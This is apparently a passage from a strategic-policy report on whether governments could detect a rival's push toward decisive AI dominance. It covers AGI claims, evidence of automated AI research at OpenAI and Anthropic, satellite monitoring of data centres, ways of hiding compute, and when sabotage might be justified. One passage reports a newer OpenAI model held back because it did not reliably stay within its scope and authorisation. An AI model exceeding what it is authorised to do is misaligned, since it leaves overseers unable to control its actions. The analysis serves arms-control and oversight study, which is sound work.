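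Independent testers could help if they fixed a definition in advance and used problems the developer had never seen. The panel in the October 2025 contract might have done something like this. Walsh doubts that any single test for AGI can exist, because the abilities involved are so varied. Even with a perfect test, a rival would not know whether the model's owner could turn those abilities into a decisive lead.

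A rival would probably learn most from whether the company and its government acted as though the claim were true, especially if that meant giving something up. A company that thought it had a decisive technology would have reason to stop selling access to it, and its government would want to guard the computers and the people who understood them. According to press reports in March 2025, DeepSeek's owner was holding some researchers' passports. This suggests that someone thought their knowledge was worth protecting, but it doesn't come close to showing that they had built AGI. OpenAI, by contrast, promised Astra to ordinary paying subscribers within days, and Washington raised no objection, so neither behaved as though the model could decide the contest with China.

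Costly behaviour can still be ambiguous. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that OpenAI cancelled the release of a newer Astra model in late September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. Giving up a release costs money, so the company probably had a serious reason. The obvious one is that the model was hard to control, but a suspicious rival state might think OpenAI had built something too valuable to share.

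### Do repeated claims dull the response?

Brockman's audience had heard similar claims before. In January 2025, rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI spread so widely that Altman denied them and told people to cut their expectations "100x" (Fortune, 2025). Eric Schmidt, one of MAIM's three authors, predicted that April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Windows Central reported that Altman later suggested on another podcast that the world might have passed AGI without noticing.

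Suppose an analyst thinks that a company heading for a decisive lead has a 60% chance of claiming AGI, and that any other company has only a 10% chance. A claim is then six times as likely to come from a company heading for a decisive lead as from one that isn't, given one company of each kind. It raises p from 0.10 to 0.40, which is enough for the government in the earlier example to act. After several empty claims, the analyst raises the second estimate to 50%. The next claim then raises p only to about 0.12, even if the claim is true.

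This makes a false alarm less likely to start a crisis, but a rival may also ignore a true claim and discover the truth later, from more alarming evidence and with less time to respond. Analysts who ignore claims of "AGI" can still study what a company says about how it builds its models. At the Astra briefing, OpenAI said that it had used more than 100,000 specialised chips at one site in Texas, and that earlier models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. Siegler thinks that this use of AI to build AI, if it accelerates, is arguably far more important than any declaration of AGI.

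## Could a state tell that a rival has automated its AI research?

OpenAI took a small step towards automated AI research when it used earlier models to help train Astra. In automated research, AI systems design, run and interpret AI experiments with little or no human help. A rival would have more reason to fear automated research than any single product, because the research could speed itself up. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call the fully autonomous version an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the most plausible path to AI dominance. They were answering Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubted that the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart.

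If two rivals do research at the same speed, a six-month lead stays the same. But if the leader automates its research and works ten times faster, it does ten years' worth of research in the following year, and the rival ends that year nine and a half years of work behind. The tenfold speed is an assumption, and progress might be slower if researchers run short of computing power for experiments or new ideas become harder to find. The acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of making the next one.

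Automation also spreads task by task, so it has no obvious starting date. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, one task after another, and AI does some of the tasks in almost no time. Automating 50 of the hours doubles the speed of research, and automating 90 makes it ten times faster. Automating one more hour raises the speed only to about 11 times, but going from 98 hours to 99 doubles it, from 50 times to 100. An outsider could tell these two steps apart only by knowing exactly how much human work was left. Because most of the acceleration comes from the last few tasks, a government that tracked the share of work done by AI would see little effect for a long time and then have to react quickly.

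Even a company may not know when it has crossed a threshold it set for itself. In a public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

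### How far has automation gone?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August coding agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour in its research organisation. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

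OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. In November it published new figures, based on an updated method, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to delegate only tasks that suit agents, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

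Agents also needed steering on longer work. OpenAI reported in September that humans had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

Doing an assigned task well is also different from having a good idea. Some benchmarks test whether agents can improve the algorithms that train AI models. In a July note, METR (2026) pointed out that most of these benchmarks either include no human score for comparison or show only what people achieve in 8 or 40 hours. It also warned that agents might solve many "textbook" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use.

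According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before.

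METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. If both judgements are right, a company's research can speed up a great deal long before it is automated. Full autonomy, the point at which Hendrycks and Khoja say disruption would clearly be warranted, is therefore a rather late point to watch for.

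The finding was also public, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported it the same day. No rival government is known to have acted against Anthropic because of it.

### What else could speed up progress?

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from other developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced it in late 2025.

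One such factor could be reasoning training, which teaches models to work through a problem before answering. The research group Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began to improve faster at about the time reasoning models appeared, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. In a post to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's scores sped up in a similar way in late 2025.

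dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR itself gets only 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the METR assessment as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, may be less than a year away. If informed people in the same country can disagree this much about a published graph, intelligence agencies in Beijing and Washington could too.

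### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published another measure of progress, the pretraining loss of its models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the loss (or log-perplexity) is lower the more probability the model gives to the correct next piece. OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

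*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits a line with one bend to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 50% would give it about 51% after a year at the old rate, or about 58% after a year at the new rate. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

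The bend is evidence that OpenAI got better at pretraining, but it does not show who or what found the improvements. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. This explanation fits a remark by OpenAI's president, reported by The Decoder, that GPT-5.5 capped a two-year research effort. It also fits figures that Mowshowitz (2026) highlights in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, which show that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as the older GPT-4.5. Part of the acceleration may therefore be a recovery from a long stall.

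An analyst would need to know how much computing power went into each model, which changes to the method mattered, and how much of the work on those changes was done by AI to separate the explanations. OpenAI's loss figures don't include this information. Some of the bend could also come from the measurement, since OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces after GPT-4 and before GPT-4o, and admits that its sample of held-out code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, but Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the shape of the curve.

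Models can also improve without a matching change in loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. A company could automate its research on that stage without any change in its loss curve. The reverse mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but ECI and a similar METR index did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

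METR could do the analysis only because OpenAI chose to publish its data. The bend dates from February, but the data came out in November, so a foreign government relying on public sources would have learned of the change nine months late. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures show competitors where the company stands, but he wanted developers to adopt shared safety limits. Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A company that feared sabotage would have good reason to stop publishing such curves.

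### Signs that an outsider could watch

Each of the signs below could come from automated research, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How automation could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores rise faster | AI finds better training methods | People found a new technique, or tuned models to the tests |
| Customers face higher prices or tighter limits | The company gives the computing power to its research agents | Demand has outgrown the supply of chips |
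| The company hires fewer engineers | Agents do their work | It is cutting costs |
| Researchers stop publishing | They have found methods worth hiding | They are protecting trade secrets |
| New models appear more often | Each one takes less time to develop | The company splits the same progress into more releases |
| Insiders call for a slowdown | They have seen something alarming | They want regulation for other reasons |

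Test scores are the easiest evidence to follow, but they are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Public contests offer another clue. A study in METR's *Notes* separates the contributions of humans and agents to the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anyone can repeat this kind of analysis, but a company that had automated its research would be unlikely to enter its best methods in a public contest.

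Prices for computing power might rise if better algorithms made each chip more useful, but a rush of new customers would have the same effect. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a possible rise of this kind in 2026. Changes inside a company's research programme are harder to see. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability, and over the following week the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in certain training experiments fell by 59.2%. But researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. Someone who could measure only the total computing power in use would have noticed almost nothing, and satellite images of the data centres would not have helped.

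A halt in scientific publication has revealed a secret programme before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He could infer this because physicists had published freely until shortly before. AI companies have kept their best methods secret for years for commercial reasons, so further secrecy would stand out much less.

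Public warnings from insiders are just as ambiguous. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules over the same September weekend that OpenAI described this acceleration. A foreign analyst could take the call as evidence that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough, or distrust it, as Vice President Vance distrusted the companies' requests for regulation.

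### Would spies do better?

A leak, a human source or an intercepted message could reveal details that outsiders can't see. At OpenAI, for example, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions. OpenAI published this itself, but a source inside a more secretive company might pass on a similar detail. It would be good evidence that agents were doing useful work, but weak evidence that they could soon work without people.

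Statistics on code would be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic has said that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions each researcher must then be more than twice as productive as before, but some of his colleagues disagree. AI agents may produce code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, or let a team test many more ideas without finding more good ones.

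Intercepted emails would mostly reveal what employees believe. Anthropic cited a survey of its staff in its February 2026 risk report, but in a review that May, METR (2026) concluded that the answers provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. An agency reading employees' private messages would also have to rely on such estimates, with less chance to ask follow-up questions.

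METR's team at Anthropic had the company's cooperation and better access than most spies could hope to get. The team still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Better espionage could help a government learn what a rival knows about its own progress, but the rival itself may not know whether it is close to full automation.

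### Arnold's objection to MAIM

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that states could tell when a rival's project has become dangerous, as MAIM requires. Chips, data centres and computing power are poor measures of progress, because new algorithms or better use of data can matter as much. Progress may come in spurts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. The work is spread over many companies and sites. And the spying that MAIM requires can cause a crisis, because a spy who monitors a project can also steal from it.

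Arnold's best evidence that a state can miss a rival's progress is DeepSeek's R1. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, even though DeepSeek was a known company that published its work. Arnold also imagines a false alarm, in which China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and Washington concludes that China is racing ahead and orders sabotage.

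In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they argue that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. To reduce the risk, they propose that states discuss red lines, inspect one another's data centres and try mild forms of sabotage before severe ones. They agree that "AGI" is too vague a threshold and offer the intelligence recursion as a better one. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet other states seem unwilling to test the limit.

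The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. Both sides would know that a blackout was serious, even if they disagreed about the limit, but a company could move from AI-assisted to fully autonomous research without any visible sign outside. Inspections could help, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept them only once deterrence gives them a strong reason to. Until then, deterrence would depend on the intelligence that Arnold distrusts. His argument is weaker for China's leading developers, because many of them publish their model weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, although the published version may not be the company's best.

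### What Chinese developers say about self-improvement

Chinese companies openly discuss automating AI research. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described three stages on the path to superintelligence and called the last one self-iteration. In March 2026 the Shanghai company MiniMax said its new M2.7 model had taken part in its own development and could handle 30% to 50% of one research team's workflow. In one experiment, the model spent more than 100 rounds changing the software through which it works, testing each change and keeping those that helped. Its results on internal tests improved by 30%.

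MiniMax's announcement was weak evidence that a Chinese developer had begun to automate its research, though a worried American official could quote it as proof. The company was promoting a product, and the software around a model is easier to improve than the method used to train it. OpenAI and Anthropic were describing similar or greater use of AI in their own work. Since developers in both countries now advertise self-improvement, another such announcement is unlikely to change many minds.

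### Comparing a false alarm with a missed one

Suppose that a rival that automates its research will gain a decisive lead unless someone stops it. With the invented values used earlier, a government loses 10 units by attempting sabotage, which has a 30% chance of averting a loss of 100. If it acts on a false alarm, it loses 10 units for nothing. If it ignores a true alarm, it saves those 10 units but gives up an expected 30, so it is 20 units worse off. Because missing a true alarm is twice as harmful as acting on a false one, the government should act once the probability that the rival has automated its research passes one third.

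Suppose a government's analysts see a 5% chance that a rival has automated its AI research. They watch for a sign that appears in 80% of cases where the rival has done so and 10% of cases where it hasn't. Out of 1,000 such situations, the rival has automated in 50, and the sign appears in 40 of them. It also appears in 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are true, or about 30%. That is slightly too few to justify acting on every alarm, because the government would spend 1,350 units to avert an expected loss of 1,200.

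A second sign of the same quality would raise the probability to about 77% if it were independent of the first, but the signs in the table often aren't independent. For example, a single new training technique could make test scores rise faster and new models appear more often without any automation. The error rates here are also guesses, because there is not yet a confirmed case of fully automated AI research to test the signs against.

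The stakes matter even more than the error rates. Arnold calls the cost of missing a true breakthrough existential. If the loss is 1,000 units instead of 100, the government should act at any probability above 3.3%, so its initial estimate of 5% would justify acting without any further sign. But if retaliation could raise the cost of sabotage above 30 units while the loss stays at 100, the government should hold back even when it is certain. Two officials who agree on the evidence could therefore give opposite advice if they estimate these costs differently.

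They might also disagree about how long they can wait. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond to a first sign with more spying or a private warning. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks it could take only days or weeks. If he is right, a government that waited for a second sign might be too late, and one that feared this would be tempted to act on the first.

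## What can satellite images of data centres reveal?

Automated research leaves few traces outside a company, but the computers it needs fill buildings that anyone can see in satellite images. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs bulky equipment to supply power and remove heat. Much of this equipment is outdoors, and an analyst who measures it can estimate how many chips are inside.

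Epoch AI runs a public database built on this idea, and its *Methodology* explains the steps. Analysts learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other databases and Epoch AI's earlier work. They then look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new buildings, but counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

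Permit applications provide some of the information that satellite images don't. American operators need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators. The application usually lists the number and power of the generators, and sometimes includes blueprints. The generators' combined power often roughly matches the site's peak demand, though less so at the largest sites.

The cooling equipment gives a second estimate. At Google's data centre in Omaha, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, put the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. But when Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to a different kind of cooler at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

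According to manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or double what Epoch AI's model predicts. When Epoch AI checked its results against other evidence, they were between 77% and 118% of the reference figure. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. However, it tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger.

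### From cooling fans to a training run

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where it trained GPT-6 Astra, has eight similar buildings. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power each building needs, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Dividing that by 1.4, Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overheads, leaves 105 megawatts for the computers, compared with the 103 megawatts reported by the site's developer, Crusoe.

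The first buildings use Nvidia's GB200 systems, in which each AI chip draws up to about 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and the network, which gives roughly 2,090 watts per chip. At that rate, 103 megawatts can supply about 49,000 chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 50,000 chips for the first building.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that Astra's training run was OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 of these chips, or about two buildings' worth. Each chip can do at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit format that most leading developers use for training, so 100,000 chips can do at most about 5 × 10²⁰ a second. Training runs reach only part of that speed. If Astra's averaged 30% of it for 90 days, it took about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. By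 Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to use more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

The 30% and the 90 days are guesses, because OpenAI has not published either figure. At 20% for 60 days, the total would be about 0.5 × 10²⁷ operations, and at 40% for 150 days about 2.6 × 10²⁷, or about five times as many. An outsider therefore knows much less about how OpenAI used its chips than about how many it had.

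Even a rough power estimate can rule out large errors, though. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 "Grace Blackwell NVLink72", which the article takes to mean server racks. Each rack holds 72 AI chips, so 100,000 racks would need about 15 gigawatts. The computers at the finished Abilene site draw only about 0.8 gigawatts, so he must have meant chips.

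### How much warning did the Texas site give?

The dates below come from Epoch AI's page on the site, except for the completion of the first shell, which Cleanview dates to December 2024. Epoch AI inferred several of its dates from images, company statements and permits together.

| Date | What happened | Months before Astra's release |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Builders begin clearing land | 27 |
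| December 2024 | They finish the first building's shell | 21 |
| June 2025 | Oracle starts delivering racks of chips | 15 |
| 26 September 2025 | The first building is fully running | 11 |
| 24 December 2025 | The second is running, for about 100,000 chips in all | 8 |
| 23 May 2026 | The third and fourth are running | 3 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra | 0 |

A rival watching Abilene would have had more than two years' notice of a very large data centre, and about eight months' notice that the site could support a training run on Astra's scale. But the images did not show that Astra itself was coming. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) records that the earlier GPT-5.5 was also trained at Abilene. In March 2026 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was training a model there that he hoped would be the best in the world. *GPT-6*, a web page that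 collects such remarks, assumes that he meant GPT-6, but he might have meant GPT-5.5, which OpenAI called its smartest model seven weeks later.

Images alone would also have given the wrong start date for some buildings. The third and fourth looked complete on 24 March 2026, but few cars were parked beside them. Oracle, which owns the chips, posted on 22 April that 200 megawatts were in operation. This suggested that only the first two buildings were running, so Epoch AI estimated that the third and fourth started about a month later.

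Forecasts based on a company's plans are even less reliable. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI planned to expand the Abilene data centre to 2.1 gigawatts but then moved the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over a 900-megawatt site next door.

Satellite images can at least show when a developer has exaggerated its progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna therefore appears to have exaggerated, unless it meant something unusual by "steel structures". A government that fears a rival's announced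 project could use such images to check how urgent the danger is.

### What the images leave out

The same chips can train a new model, run research experiments or answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same from above in each case. Outsiders often don't know whose work the chips are doing, because AI companies rent computing power under secret contracts. Thermal images reveal a little more. Payload reports that the British company SatVu sells thermal satellite images that can show when a data centre comes online. A site that stays equally hot day and night might be training a model, since customers use AI less at night, but a company can also fill the quiet hours with experiments.

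A site's size is also a poor guide to the quality of the models trained there. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI used less computing power for the newer model because it got more from the later stages of training. Satellite images could not have shown this change of method.

Some large sites do not belong to a leading AI project. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power probably goes to work outside these projects. A government that added up a rival's data centres and treated the total as the size of the rival's effort to build AGI would overestimate the threat, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

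In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted that images could reveal even the number of chips or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that nobody can see chips through a roof, but says images are useful for checking construction and broadly estimating capacity. Judging by Abilene, such estimates can be quite good when companies and permits supply much of the detail. Heim and Pilz's doubts are more convincing when that detail is missing.

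### Why China is harder to measure

Less public information is available about data centres in China. At Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, analysts had to infer from small visual clues whether buildings were running. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured blur. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* treats such blurs, water vapour above the cooling towers and parked cars as signs of activity. It estimates the site's power at 170 megawatts and its computing power as equal to that of 81,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, this is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest known site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

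The estimate depends heavily on which chips a data centre contains. Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Horinger about 480. An American analyst who knew Horinger's power but assumed it was full of Nvidia's newest chips would estimate that it had about 210,000 H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times Epoch AI's figure. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the share of racks reportedly in use in the surrounding district.

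Even a perfect count of chips on Chinese soil would miss the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to these companies, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says they apparently don't tell Washington either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs rules requiring providers to identify their customers, because otherwise it can't know how China uses its computing power. A Chinese developer could train a model in a data centre that American analysts have attributed to someone else.

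### Could a state hide a large data centre?

A state that wanted to hide a project could divide it among small sites. The 100,000 chips used for Astra need about 206 megawatts. Split evenly among ten sites, they would need about 21 megawatts at each. The Federation of American Scientists calls a data centre "hyperscale" from about 50 to 100 megawatts. It warns that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no distinctive features.

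Splitting a training run between sites is harder than splitting up the chips, because chips training the same model must keep exchanging updates to it, and long-distance links are slow. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo that lets groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, though they tested it on small models. According to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, China opened a computing network in December 2025 that connects 40 cities and reportedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The claim came without details of a large training run, which makes it weaker evidence that states can hide a leading project.

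A data centre can also look like an ordinary building. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. In China, substations are often indoors too. xAI put its first Colossus computer in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, so a search for cleared land would have missed it. Epoch AI expects designs without visible cooling to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

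Putting the site underground would hide the buildings, but not the excavation or the heat. Two buildings like those at Abilene together need about 294 megawatts, roughly as much as 240,000 American homes, and nearly all of it becomes heat. Vents or cooling towers would reveal the site. The operator could instead discharge the heat into a river. A river carrying 100 cubic metres of water a second would warm by only about 0.7°C, which would be difficult to notice without knowing where to look. The CIA found Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow years before it was running, but the agency was already watching Iran's nuclear programme closely.

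The Federation of American Scientists thinks public satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown sites, as opposed to monitoring known ones. Epoch AI's searches support this. It identified Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, only after the *New York Times* pointed them out, and found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while studying one of Meta's. In November 2025 its database covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 2026 the share was 46%, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Some of the rest is missing because Epoch AI gives priority to large, recent sites, not because it went undetected. Governments also have better satellites, but hardly any of these owners were trying to hide their data centres.

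In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that governments locate AI chips by combining sales records, power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Sales records can show that chips are missing, unusual power use can narrow the search to a region, and satellite images can identify buildings for inspectors to enter.

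Chip records would be most useful for detecting a large project. If a state has bought a million chips and outsiders have located 600,000, they know to look for the rest. But if their estimate of the total could be off by 10% in either direction, they might not be able to tell a hidden site with 100,000 chips from a counting error. Smuggling makes the estimate less certain, and so does domestic production, which foreign governments can't track through sales records.

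Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because leading AI projects need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But their plan also relies on cooperation. It would bar anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site, and governments could not enforce that limit by satellite. Without an agreement, a government would have no compulsory reports or inspections. It would probably still find a careless project on Abilene's scale, but it could easily miss a careful one divided among small buildings.

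### Is a new data centre a trigger or a warning indicator?

A large data centre does well on most of the six tests for a trigger. Outsiders can see it, date the main stages of its construction and usually learn who owns it. They also have time to act, because construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years at the sites in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). A missile could destroy the completed centre.

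Satellite images of a data centre reveal little about a country's future power. The size of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant pointed to a bomb programme, but a data centre's size shows little about its purpose, since a company with millions of customers wants the largest site it can afford. Companies would build most of these sites whether or not their country was heading for a decisive lead, so seeing one should hardly change a rival's estimate of the probability of such a lead. A site that made no commercial sense, such as a huge one with air defences and no paying customers, would be more informative.

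A record-breaking data centre doesn't stand out for long, either. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A government that didn't act on one record would have little reason to act on the next. Construction is therefore better used as a warning sign, and would probably trigger a crisis only in combination with other evidence.

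An attack would also be hard to time. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computer power, with $26 billion going on servers and networks and $12 billion on land, buildings and power supply. Bombing the site before the chips arrive would destroy less than a third of its eventual value, and the owner could send the chips elsewhere. Bombing it after training ends would not destroy the model if the owner had kept copies elsewhere. An attack aimed at Astra would have had to come while OpenAI was training it, probably between late December 2025, when Abilene first had about 100,000 chips running, and August 2026, when OpenAI was already restricting its use. Satellite images could not have shown when the training began or ended.

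### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three commercial data centres in the Gulf run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon said that drones directly struck two in the UAE and that another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power to equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline, and that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

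Iranian drone strikes disrupted about 60 Amazon services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and affected customers included banks and payment firms. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* reports that some disruption continued on 11 March.

Iran was retaliating for a major American and Israeli assault, and it also struck other targets in the UAE and neighbouring countries. Its Revolutionary Guards reportedly said they targeted the Bahrain site because it ran work for the American military. That reason applies to only one of the three sites, and Amazon did not say that site was hit directly.

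Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, links the strikes to AI's growing strategic role. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, though the military has not disclosed whether the attack affected it. AI may therefore have been part of the military work that the Guards wanted to stop. But the Guards said they struck the sites for supporting a war already under way, and there is no sign that they were trying to prevent the United States from developing stronger AI. Damage to these sites could not have interrupted OpenAI's training in Texas.

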